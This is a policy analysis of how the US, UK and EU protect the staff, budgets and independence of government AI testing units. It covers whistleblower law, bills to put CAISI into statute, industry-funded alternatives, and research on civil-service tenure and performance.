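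A British evaluator's case is harder to win than an American's in one respect, because the disclosure must be the main reason for her dismissal, whereas in the US it only has to contribute. But if she applies within seven days of losing her job and looks likely to win, a tribunal can order the department to keep paying her until the full hearing. That would help her far more than back pay several years later. She loses the protection if making the disclosure was a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act.

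Civil servants can also complain that someone has asked them to break the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty and objectivity. If the department doesn't resolve the complaint, the independent Civil Service Commission can investigate and make recommendations, though it can't enforce them. An evaluator could use this process if a superior told them to describe a failed safety test as a success.

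EU officials must report serious wrongdoing to their superiors or directly to the EU's anti-fraud office, and the staff rules protect those who do so honestly. An official can go to the European Parliament, the Ombudsman or certain other EU bodies only after reporting to the anti-fraud office or her own institution and giving it time to act. The recipient of the report sets this period based on the case's complexity and must tell her within 60 days how long it will be. The same rules apply to the contract staff who do much of the EU AI Office's technical work.

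The staff rules also let an official object in writing to an order she thinks is irregular, and her superior must reply in writing. If a more senior official confirms the order, she has to obey unless it is clearly illegal or breaches safety standards. She at least has a document showing who insisted on the order, and some superiors would withdraw an order rather than sign it.

The British and EU systems both leave officials little room to sign open letters. British officials must generally avoid public criticism of government policy. In 2001 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the dismissal of Bernard Connolly, a Commission official who had published, without permission, a book attacking European monetary union. An American evaluator probably has more freedom to criticise policy in her own time, provided she can wait for a court to confirm it.

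### Who the new AI whistleblower laws cover

Recent AI whistleblower legislation mainly covers company staff. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to federal or state authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors of companies that work on AI. Neither would give a CAISI evaluator a new claim against the Commerce Department.

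The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. It protects public- and private-sector workers in the member states, so it can help an inspector at a national AI regulator. It doesn't cover European Commission employees, so engineers at the EU AI Office have to rely on the EU's staff rules.

Government evaluators still benefit indirectly, because a company engineer with legal protection can tell them about a test that her employer hid. But the engineer's right to report the hidden test might then be clearer than the evaluator's right to report that her own department ignored it. Congress could remove that imbalance by extending Grassley's bill to federal employees and contractors who test AI, and letting them go to an ordinary court if OSC or the MSPB hasn't acted within six months.

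## Where the unit sits and who controls its budget

Whistleblower law can help an evaluator whose department punishes her for a report, but it offers very little if the department lawfully closes her whole unit or spends the unit's money on something else. How easily a department can do either depends largely on the unit's legal form and who funds it.

### Six ways to house a testing unit

A government that wants AI models tested can put the testers in a ministry, a science agency, a body with its own statute or an independent commission. It can also pay a contractor to run a laboratory, or let the industry fund a standards body under public supervision. The first row of the table describes British practice, and the other rows describe American practice.

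| Form | Who can abolish it | Who can cut its money | Who can replace its leader | Who can change its remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office inside a ministry | Ministers, in days or weeks | Ministers, during the year | Senior officials, in weeks or months under employment rules | Ministers, in a day |
| Unit of a science agency | The department's Secretary, in weeks | Congress each year, or the Secretary sooner | The Secretary, in a day | The Secretary or President, in a day |
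| Statutory testing body | Congress, usually in a year or more | Congress each year | The Secretary, in a day unless the statute forbids it | Congress for its legal duties, the Secretary for its priorities |
| Independent commission | Congress, usually in a year or more | Congress each year, unless it lives on fees | The President, in a day since *Slaughter* | Congress for its powers, the commissioners for its priorities |
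| Contractor-run laboratory | The sponsoring department, usually when the contract ends | Congress each year, or the department project by project | The contractor, often under pressure from the department | The department, by changing the work it orders |
| Industry-funded body | Its members, or Congress if membership is compulsory | The companies, when their pledges end | Its board | Its board, with the supervising agency's approval |

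In Britain, closing a statutory body can take years. The government announced in August 2010 that it would abolish the Audit Commission, which audited English councils. This required an Act of Parliament, and the commission didn't close until March 2015. By contrast, the technology department that houses UK AISI disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September 2023 without a public announcement.

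A statute gives less protection in the US than the table suggests. Congress wrote USAID, the foreign aid agency, into law in 1998. In early 2025, within weeks of taking office, the Trump administration put most of the agency's staff on leave, and by July the State Department had absorbed what was left.

### The legal basis of the three AI bodies

A Commerce Secretary decided to create CAISI, so a Secretary can also close it. Its remit is just as easy to change. Budd pointed out in his letter that the June 2026 order on AI security, which needed no vote in Congress, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency the job of measuring how well models can hack. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the first draft didn't include the words giving NIST's director a part in the process. In October, again without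 needing a vote in Congress, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under his intelligence director, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

Belonging to NIST does give CAISI some protection. In 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out Allen Astin, the director of NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards. The bureau had found that a battery additive called AD-X2 didn't work, and Weeks complained that it had given too little weight to how the product fared in the market. Scientists across the country protested, many of the bureau's staff threatened to resign, and Weeks reinstated Astin within months.

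A few dozen evaluators couldn't mount a protest like that alone. They would need the rest of NIST to support them as colleagues, and CAISI may find that support hard to get because it is new and many of its staff are on short appointments. The case also shows the drawback of placing the unit in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business.

UK AISI has no statute either. Ministers created it inside their department and could merge, rename or close it in the same way. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government planned to make it an arm's-length body and turn companies' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties. No government bill to do this is known to have reached Parliament, so it is unclear what protection the staff would get. An arm's-length body normally has its own board and chief executive, but ministers usually appoint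 the board and set the budget.

The EU AI Office has a firmer basis. The Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024 and placed it in the department for digital policy, which means it could reorganise the office quickly. But the AI Act, adopted that June, gives the Commission a legal duty to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission could remove that duty only by persuading the European Parliament and the member states to change the law.

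The Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts, who must be independent of the companies. If the panel suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. Panel members mostly earn their living elsewhere, so they can raise risks that an engineer on a short contract might not want to pursue. But the Commission chooses the members, their terms last only two years, and they depend on the Commission to get company documents.

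### The bills to put CAISI into law

The American bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

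The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish the centre within NIST and require it to evaluate both American and foreign models. A Secretary who closed the centre or stopped testing American models would then be breaking the law. The requirement to test American models matters because nearly all of CAISI's published assessments have been of Chinese ones.

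The bill does almost nothing to protect the staff, though. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would need only suitable experience and would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Evaluators would get no new right of appeal and no procedure for dissent.

The bill would also let the Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual laws on appointment and pay, and pay them as much as the Vice President, who earns a little under $300,000. This would help CAISI compete with industry for staff. The bill doesn't waive the laws on dismissal, so these experts would probably gain the ordinary protections after a trial period, but the centre's best-paid evaluators would still owe their jobs to a political appointee.

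Under the bill, the director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so publication would be optional, but the decision would at least be the director's. If the bill had been in force in June 2026, a director whom the White House told to stop publishing could have replied that Congress had left the choice to the director, but the Secretary could then have appointed a new director.

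Companies would get stronger guarantees than the staff. The centre couldn't publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. These limits most naturally cover documents and data that a company hands over, but a company's lawyers could argue that they also cover what an unreleased model did in a test, since only the company could have supplied the model. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating that the government owns the results of its tests.

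The ban on regulatory use gives companies less reason to attack an evaluator, because her findings can't lead to a fine, but it also makes the findings less useful to the public.

The director would get a seat in any AI policy process the White House convenes and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would address the administration's complaint that CAISI is too far from decisions on AI, while keeping its staff in the Commerce Department.

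The arrangement would expire after five years. If the bill became law in January 2027, evaluators would have to plan for the centre's possible closure in January 2032, and companies unhappy with their results could lobby against renewal.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February, would also put the centre in NIST, with no expiry date. Its mission would be milder, mainly to help companies and agencies develop voluntary good practice. Companies would decide which of their material was confidential, and only they and the centre could see it. That would stop White House officials from reading confidential files, but it would also stop CAISI from sharing them with British testers. The section that creates the centre doesn't mention a director for it or the dismissal of its staff.

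The third text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre but, unlike the other two, wouldn't require it to be in NIST, so a Secretary could put it closer to his own office. Large developers would have to hire licensed private auditors, who would report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would then receive findings from people the Secretary doesn't employ. But the companies would choose and pay the auditors, so the auditors would have their own reasons to avoid offending them.

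Short amendments to H.R. 9363, such as requiring publication by a deadline and giving the director a fixed term, would protect the evaluators better.

### What the official budgets guarantee

The Associated Press figure of $10 million a year for CAISI is correct, but only as an upper limit. The statement that Congress issued with the 2026 budget, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" of NIST's money to expand its AI work through CAISI.

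The first phrase sets a minimum and the second a maximum, so NIST could spend $4 million on CAISI and the other $6 million on different AI research and still follow the instruction. Congress could protect the centre better by changing "up to" to "no less than". Putting the figure in the budget law itself would help more, because agencies usually follow these statements but don't legally have to.

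The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of about $80 million for UK AISI. The institute has put its budget at £66 million a year, somewhat under $90 million at recent exchange rates, so "one-eighth" is about right. The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it shares the Commission's staff and administrative budget.

NIST's overall budget can swing widely. The administration asked for $831.9 million for the 2026 budget year, a cut of about $628 million, according to NIST (2025). Congress was more generous that year and gave it $1.85 billion, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which a group of House members urged appropriators to keep funding the AI work. But CAISI's maximum funding is only about half of 1 per cent of NIST's total, and few members would notice if it disappeared.

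H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 experts.

Annual budgets give legislators a regular chance to punish a unit without dismissing anyone or giving a reason. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for two decades, though the law that created the office is still in force. Critics called the office slow and unnecessary, and some Republicans had resented its doubts about missile defence.

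Multi-year money makes this harder. It also protects against a newer tactic, the "pocket rescission", in which the President asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the budget year that they expire before Congress responds. Trump did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025, and the Supreme Court let him withhold most of it while a lawsuit continued. Money available for three years doesn't expire until the end of the third September, so the tactic can work only in the last year.

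British departments already have multi-year budgets, currently up to 2028–29 for day-to-day spending. But this protects UK AISI less than it protects its department, because ministers can move money within the department. The EU plans its spending over seven years, which gives the Commission's staff steadier funding than their American counterparts have, although the current plan ends in 2027.

Funding a unit through company fees shifts some power over it from the legislature to the companies. Industry fees cover nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration, and drug companies pay the largest share. Congress renews the main fees every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate targets, largely for the speed of reviews. An AI testing body funded this way would probably have to bargain over how long it could hold a model before release.

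Independent funding does little to protect an agency if the person entitled to request the money wants the agency to shrink. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need its next payment.

### A laboratory run by a contractor

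The US Energy Department owns most of its national laboratories but pays universities, companies or partnerships of the two to run them. The scientists work for the contractor, so the President can't fire them or move their posts into Schedule Policy/Career, and the contractor can pay more than the federal scale allows. The laboratories already have secure computers and experts on nuclear and biological weapons. The Senate bill would have NIST and the Energy Department use the laboratories for a joint testing programme, with classified facilities if necessary.

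However, the contractor depends on one main customer. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in 2013 that argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. Laboratory reviewers had cleared it, but after a congressional aide raised concerns, the laboratory decided that it contained classified information. Los Alamos dismissed Doyle in 2014, so nobody in government had to sign a dismissal letter. The laboratory said he was part of a wider layoff, but Doyle believed the dismissal was retaliation.

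The department also needs to be able to replace a contractor that performs badly, because contracts that could never end would protect incompetent managers along with honest scientists. In 2003, the Energy Department decided to open the Los Alamos contract to competition because of management and security failures. The University of California had run the lab alone since 1943.

A unit with a second funder depends less on the first. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract for JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the US government on defence technology and have often criticised the government's projects. Within weeks, the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons took over the funding. An AI laboratory funded by the Commerce, Energy and Defense departments would be harder to close after one unwelcome report than one with a single sponsor.

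Contractors' employees also have one advantage over federal staff. Under a 2013 law that Congress later made permanent, those who face retaliation for reporting gross mismanagement or a danger to public safety can complain to the department's inspector general. If they have no remedy after 210 days, they can generally sue in an ordinary federal court and ask for a jury, whereas a CAISI evaluator has to go through the Merit Systems Protection Board. The law has exceptions for intelligence work, so it might not help a contractor who tests models for the NSA.

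### Hassabis's industry-funded standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would have federal oversight and a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of its money, because it would need to pay for top researchers and large amounts of computing.

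At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. Hassabis also wants the body to eventually build its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

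Demis Hassabis told Axios he hoped the U.S.-led global AI watchdog he had called for would be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). No such body is known to have opened. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Bessent had helped develop.

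This body could fix CAISI's funding shortage almost at once, and a President couldn't dismiss its evaluators directly. But they would be private employees, whom employers in most of the US can generally dismiss without a reason. Hassabis doesn't say who would appoint the board or on what grounds it could remove staff. He also runs a company whose models the body would test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each contribute $40 million a year and one threatens to leave after a damaging report. If it left, the body would lose a fifth of its income, or four times what CAISI gets now. The threat would put its director under heavy pressure to give the next test to someone else. A compulsory fee set by a fixed formula would remove that threat, though the five companies could still lobby together for easier tests.

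Nguyen and colleagues compare the funding problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by having more public members than industry members on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members can develop conflicts of their own over time. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi, a coauthor, was NIST's chief AI adviser.

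One proposal would split the work of evaluating AI models into three parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also promise money and access to their models in a single commitment lasting several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This commitment would protect evaluators the most, because a company that disliked a finding would have no early chance to retaliate. It would work only if the penalty for breaking it were large enough to matter to a very rich company.

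The body would also still face political pressure. A federal agency would supervise it, and if that agency were like the SEC, the President could probably now dismiss its commissioners at will. The companies that paid the evaluators' salaries would want government contracts and favourable export decisions, so a White House that disliked an evaluator could complain to them.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day. This would reduce the companies' influence over the budget but leave the agency's leader vulnerable to pressure from the President. A middle option is a statutory body that tests and publishes, with several years of public funding and no power to punish. Companies and politicians would have fewer ways to put pressure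 on it, but it would also be less able to stop a dangerous model.

### Whether several testers protect one another

A government gains less by silencing one team if others are likely to publish the same result. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each team that tests it has a 60 per cent chance of finding the flaw and publishing. With one team, silencing it reduces the public's chance of learning about the flaw from 60 per cent to zero. With three independent teams, the chance is about 94 per cent, and silencing one reduces it only to 84 per cent.

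This already works to some extent. UK AISI, whose staff American officials could not dismiss, published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, three months after the reported halt to CAISI's public assessments.

But the teams aren't independent, because most of them need the same company's permission. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. If there were an even chance that the company would refuse all three teams in the example, the public's chance of learning about the flaw would fall from 94 to 47 per cent, a much bigger loss than from silencing one team. Teams don't need permission to test openly released models, and the EU AI Office can demand access but needn't publish its findings.

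Secrecy rules can also limit what allied institutes publish. Allied governments normally don't release each other's classified information without permission. If CAISI gave UK AISI a classified result, UK AISI might be less free to publish a similar one, because it would have to show that it had reached its own result independently. It would often be better for the two institutes to run separate tests and compare results afterwards. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI share information and exchange staff with similar institutes in countries that aren't foreign adversaries, but it wouldn't override the classification rules. Depending on their terms, export controls like those the Commerce Department briefly put on Anthropic's models in June could also keep an unreleased model from foreign testers.

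American states provide less duplicate testing of AI models than their number suggests. Laws such as California's SB 53 make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but don't require them to give state evaluators access to models. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also override many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Supporters usually argue that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. Congress could address that concern and still let states test models, because repeating a test doesn't add another rule for companies to follow.

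Non-profit evaluators, such as METR in California, are the easiest to add. Governments could give them multi-year grants, and companies could agree to admit at least two outside teams to every pre-release test, with the same right to publish. The teams would need to design their tests separately, because teams that shared a flawed test would all miss the same problem. Some experts would repeat each other's work, which is a real drawback in a field with so few of them. The duplication is probably justified for the most dangerous capabilities, where a government or a company has the strongest reason to want a single team to stay quiet.

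## What research shows about protected and unprotected officials

Safeguards for AI testing staff, such as appeal rights and secure budgets, are worth having only if officials do better or more honest work when politicians can't easily punish them. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of that idea, mostly in post offices, customs houses and schools. Their results broadly favour protection, though they have also found drawbacks. The most important question for AI evaluators is whether a threat to their jobs changes what they report, and hardly anyone has studied it.

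### Why secure officials learn their subject

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of a legislature that employs an official for up to two periods. A policy's results depend partly on circumstances that nobody knows in advance. The official can learn about them, but only by putting time and effort into expertise that is worth less to any other employer. She won't develop that expertise if she expects to lose her job before she can benefit from it.

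Officials in the model are either "zealots", who care how policy turns out but needn't be extremists, or "slackers", who care only about pay. The legislature can't tell them apart and can't pay extra for expertise, but it can decide how much freedom an official has to set policy. By the second period, a job outside government pays more, so slackers never build expertise and always leave. A zealot may build expertise and stay, because expertise and freedom together let her move policy towards what she wants.

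Secure tenure alone gives an official no reason to turn down better pay elsewhere, and freedom to shape policy has little value to her if she may lose the job next year. If she has both, she has a reason to learn about the policies she handles. The legislature then has a reason to trust her with more decisions, because it also benefits when those decisions are well informed.

In simplified notation, a zealot studies if (1 − pz)a + p(b − d) is greater than c. Here p is her chance of keeping the job if she wants it, and a is the value to her of making informed decisions in the first period. Her gain in the second period from making informed decisions with more freedom, rather than leaving them to an uninformed newcomer, is b. The pay she gives up by staying is d, and the cost of studying is c. The share of zealots among possible recruits, z, lowers the total because, if she left, another zealot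 might take over and do the work for her.

For example, if a is 4, b is 5, d is 1, c is 6 and a quarter of recruits are zealots, the left side is 4 + 3p. An official with a 90 per cent chance of keeping her job gets 6.7, which is more than c, so she studies. With a 50 per cent chance she gets only 5.5, so she doesn't. Studying is worthwhile only if her chance is at least two in three.

In the model, only people with views about policy become experts, so a legislature that wants experts has to accept opinionated ones. This probably describes AI testing fairly well. Someone who turns down an industry salary to test models for the government is likely to have strong views about AI, as critics point out. But a government that excluded everyone with strong views might be left with people who had no reason to learn the job.

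In the model, the legislature handles the bias by limiting how far an official can move policy. A government could do something similar by letting evaluators choose the tests and write up the results while ministers decide how to respond. Gailmard and Patty also show that experts aren't worth the trouble when their views are too far from the legislature's or when there is little uncertainty to resolve. An administration might argue that AI evaluators' views are too far from its own, but it could hardly argue that they have little uncertainty to resolve.

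The theory fits AI staff less well in one respect, because some of their skills are also valuable outside government. Gailmard and Patty's argument requires only that part of an official's expertise be specific to government, and some of an evaluator's is, such as her knowledge of classified threats. But her skill at drawing out a model's hacking abilities is worth a great deal to an AI company. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), who modelled similar officials, concluded that agencies need quite different personnel policies depending on whether expertise has value in the private sector. Secure tenure is a weaker incentive to develop expertise for someone with a standing offer from a company that pays several times as much.

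### When an official reports an unwelcome result

Gailmard and Patty explain who becomes an expert, but an expert can still keep quiet. If her only choices are to report or say nothing, she reports when the value she places on reporting is greater than the chance of being punished for it multiplied by the harm the punishment would do her.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a popular model can help design a cyberattack. To use illustrative numbers, reporting it is worth $20,000 to her, counting her conscience and professional reputation, and punishment would cost her $100,000 in lost pay, stress and disruption. If her employer can fire her without giving a reason, and she thinks the chance of punishment is 30 per cent, the expected cost is $30,000 and she doesn't report it. If appeal rights cut that chance to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to $10,000 and she reports it.

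She can also soften the report. Suppose a mild version, with the worst score in an annex, is worth $12,000 to her and carries a 5 per cent chance of punishment. Its expected cost is $5,000, which leaves her $7,000 ahead. The full report is better for her only if its chance of punishment is below 13 per cent. At 15 per cent she would still rather report in full than keep quiet, but she would prefer to soften the report. Fear can therefore change how officials word their reports well before it stops them from writing any, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

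Safeguards affect an evaluator's decision to report in different ways. Appeal rights make punishment less likely, and a guaranteed return to a university job makes it less damaging. A firewall that stops ministers from burying a finding gives the evaluator more reason to risk reporting it. These effects depend on what the evaluator believes, so the dismissal of someone like Erika McEntarfer can silence people in agencies where the actual risk hasn't changed.

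Nobody has measured how likely AI evaluators are to be punished. The nearest American figure comes from a 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, which more than 42,000 people answered, about 58 per cent of those invited. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others knew it was them, about a third said they had experienced threats or reprisals. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a reprisal. The figure also leaves out people who expected retaliation and stayed silent, so frightened employees may see the risk as even higher.

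If protection lowers the chance of punishment equally for honest findings and for careless ones, an agency will get more of both. The agency still has to be able to discipline an evaluator who didn't check her software.

### Post offices and customs houses

The best evidence on political control of ordinary jobs comes from the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with hiring by examination. In *Strengthening State Capacity*, Aneja and Xu (2023) studied its effects on the US postal service, using records from 2,319 cities between 1875 and 1905. The reform first covered offices with more than 50 workers and eventually reached nearly 600 cities, so the researchers could compare changes in performance in reformed cities with changes elsewhere over the same years.

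Delivery errors fell by 15 to 20 per cent in the reformed cities. In a smaller group of cities with better data, each carrier also handled 8 to 10 per cent more mail. Errors in reformed and unreformed cities had followed similar trends before the reform, and Aneja and Xu found no sign that more staff or a lighter workload explained the improvement.

Better recruits don't seem to explain the improvement in accuracy either, since patronage appointees still made up half of the average reformed office five years later. But the reform cut departures by roughly a quarter. Before it, about 18 per cent of clerks and carriers left in a typical year, with peaks around presidential elections. Patronage appointees who were already in their jobs also stayed longer. Accuracy improved most in election years, when politicians used to dismiss staff.

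In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, Moreira and Pérez (2021) studied the same law in the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue at the time. They could use a similar design because the law required exams only in customs districts with at least 50 employees. New recruits to the jobs that required exams were 11 percentage points less likely to have come from unskilled work, and turnover over two years fell by 27 per cent. But the districts didn't collect significantly more revenue or spend less, so their revenue per dollar of cost did not clearly improve, even over 20 years.

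Both studies found that staff became more secure, but they disagree about whether the work got better. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the reform covered only eleven customs districts, too few for Moreira and Pérez to rule out a moderate improvement. Aneja and Xu note that their own estimate falls within the customs study's margin of error.

The studies also measured different things. A misdelivered letter is usually the fault of a clerk or carrier, but customs revenue also depends on trade and tariffs, and an honest, accurate officer doesn't necessarily collect more. Moreira and Pérez acknowledge that reformed districts may have cleared goods faster or applied the tariff laws more correctly, which their data wouldn't show.

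Finally, the customs reform left large gaps. It exempted low-paid jobs, and the share of staff in such jobs nearly doubled in the reformed districts. Politicians could also still choose the collectors who ran the districts. In the version they published in 2024, Moreira and Pérez treat these gaps as the main reason for the disappointing results. Accuracy is the point of an AI testing centre's work, as it is in the post office, but a politically chosen director can undo much of what protected staff achieve, as a collector could in a customs house.

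Both studies are weaker evidence for dismissal rules than they appear. As Moreira and Pérez point out, the Pendleton Act didn't give anyone tenure. The administration could therefore cite the postal results to defend Schedule Policy/Career, which keeps merit hiring without tenure. But neither study covers officials whose findings a politician wanted to suppress.

In the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu calls presidential control over staff a "double-edged sword" because a President needs to be able to direct his workers but can abuse that power for private political gain.

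### Brazilian schools and colonial governors

Mayors in Brazil control many of the jobs in local schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2018) compares towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost the 2008 or 2012 election with towns where it narrowly won. Luck decides most very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

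A year after a change of party, the replacement rate was 28 percentage points higher for headteachers and 11 points higher for teachers. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a loss about a third the size of the gain from successful reforms such as smaller classes. Schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns had no such decline, so a local recession or crime wave is an unlikely cause. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor computational differences.

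The new headteachers had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this didn't fully explain the lower scores. Staff also reported less training and less collaboration. About two-thirds of the teachers had passed an exam and had job security, but the town could still move them to other schools. A unit that protects its staff from dismissal but lets managers reassign them could have the same problem.

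Officials can also get security from a powerful friend, but this seems to make them worse at their jobs. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, examined the governors of British colonies from 1854 to 1966. He counted governors as connected if they shared ancestry, an aristocratic background, or an elite school or university with the minister in London who controlled appointments. According to Xu's own summary for Microeconomic Insights, *The costs of public sector patronage*, connected governors earned 10 per cent more because they got the better colonies. They also raised 4 per cent less revenue a year, largely because they gave more tax exemptions to settlers.

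The revenue figure is fairly convincing because Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony before and after a friend became the minister in London. Both effects disappeared after 1930, when a reform limited the minister's power over appointments. Well-connected governors slackened even though they served fixed six-year terms. The director of an AI centre could likewise have a secure term and still do favours for whoever arranged the appointment.

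### What protection costs

A protected civil service will always include people who dislike the current government. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, measured how much this harms performance by linking US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found that the partisan makeup of political appointees shifted sharply after a change of President, while that of career staff barely changed. They then studied more than 15,000 officers who manage government contracts.

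Spenkuch and colleagues compared contracts overseen by the same officers under different administrations. When an officer's party didn't hold the White House, her contracts ran over budget by an additional 1 per cent of their original value, which raised the average overrun by about 6 per cent. The effect was concentrated in large, complicated contracts, where an officer's effort makes the most difference, and those contracts were also more likely to run late.

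Spenkuch and colleagues found no evidence that managers gave these officers harder contracts or held back their careers. The most likely explanation is morale. In a large survey, federal employees said they worked harder and identified more with their agency's mission when their own party was in power. AI testing is also complicated and depends on effort that is hard to observe. An evaluator who thinks the administration is reckless might put less effort into finding the best way to test a model the administration cares about, without deciding to obstruct it.

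This harm is real, but it doesn't mean the government should replace such people. The government would lose experienced staff after each election, and the postal and Brazilian results suggest that this also does damage. Contract overruns and misdelivered letters can't be measured on a common scale, so nobody can tell from these studies which harm is larger.

Protection also makes it harder to remove people who do poor work. In *Some federal workers more likely to die than lose jobs* (2011), USA Today calculated that the federal government had fired 0.55 per cent of its staff in a year, and estimated that private companies fired about 3 per cent of theirs for poor performance. The gap is suggestive but doesn't show how many federal employees deserved to be fired. Some employees resign when a manager starts to build a case against them, and the government may have fewer poor performers or may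 tolerate them.

Glock and Mukherjee (2025), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that US states became more efficient after loosening their civil service rules, and call the evidence "convincing". Efficiency is a good reason to make dismissal quicker, but a state can issue licences faster without its scientists becoming more willing to report bad news.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, slackers stay in government only if it pays them better than their alternatives. That is somewhat reassuring for AI units, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. However, everyone in the model has the same outside offer. In reality, weak evaluators may have no offer from industry, so they have more reason to stay than their ablest colleagues do. Strong protection after a short probation would make this problem worse, which is a good argument for using the probation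 year to judge people's work seriously.

Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, compared the management scores that George W. Bush's administration gave to 1,016 federal programmes. Programmes run by appointees from Bush's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career managers. Among programmes with the most reliable scores, those run by appointees of any kind scored about 9 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the rest.

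The comparison is observational, and a President may send loyalists to programmes that are already in trouble or that he wants to shrink. The gap was also smaller and statistically uncertain in conservative agencies. But the scores came from the President's own budget office, which had no obvious reason to mark his appointees down.

Spenkuch and colleagues found that officials do better work under a President they agree with. This is probably compatible with Gallo and Lewis's result, because the two studies compared different things. A contract officer who gets a President she agrees with gains enthusiasm and keeps her experience, whereas a campaign worker who takes over a programme brings enthusiasm but may know little about it. A government that wants its priorities carried out would probably do better to persuade experienced staff than to replace them with loyal newcomers.

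### Surveys of government scientists

None of these studies asked officials whether they were afraid. Several surveys have asked scientists this, but most recipients didn't respond.

In 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, sent a questionnaire to nearly 5,500 scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency, and 1,586 (about 29 per cent) replied. Sixty per cent of those who replied said they had personally experienced political interference in the previous five years. Around three in ten felt they couldn't speak candidly inside the agency without fear of retaliation.

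Those percentages describe only the scientists who replied. Among everyone who was sent the survey, the share afraid to speak candidly could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were afraid, to about 80 per cent, if all of them were. Angry scientists have more reason to answer a campaign group's questions, while frightened ones may not trust a promise of anonymity.

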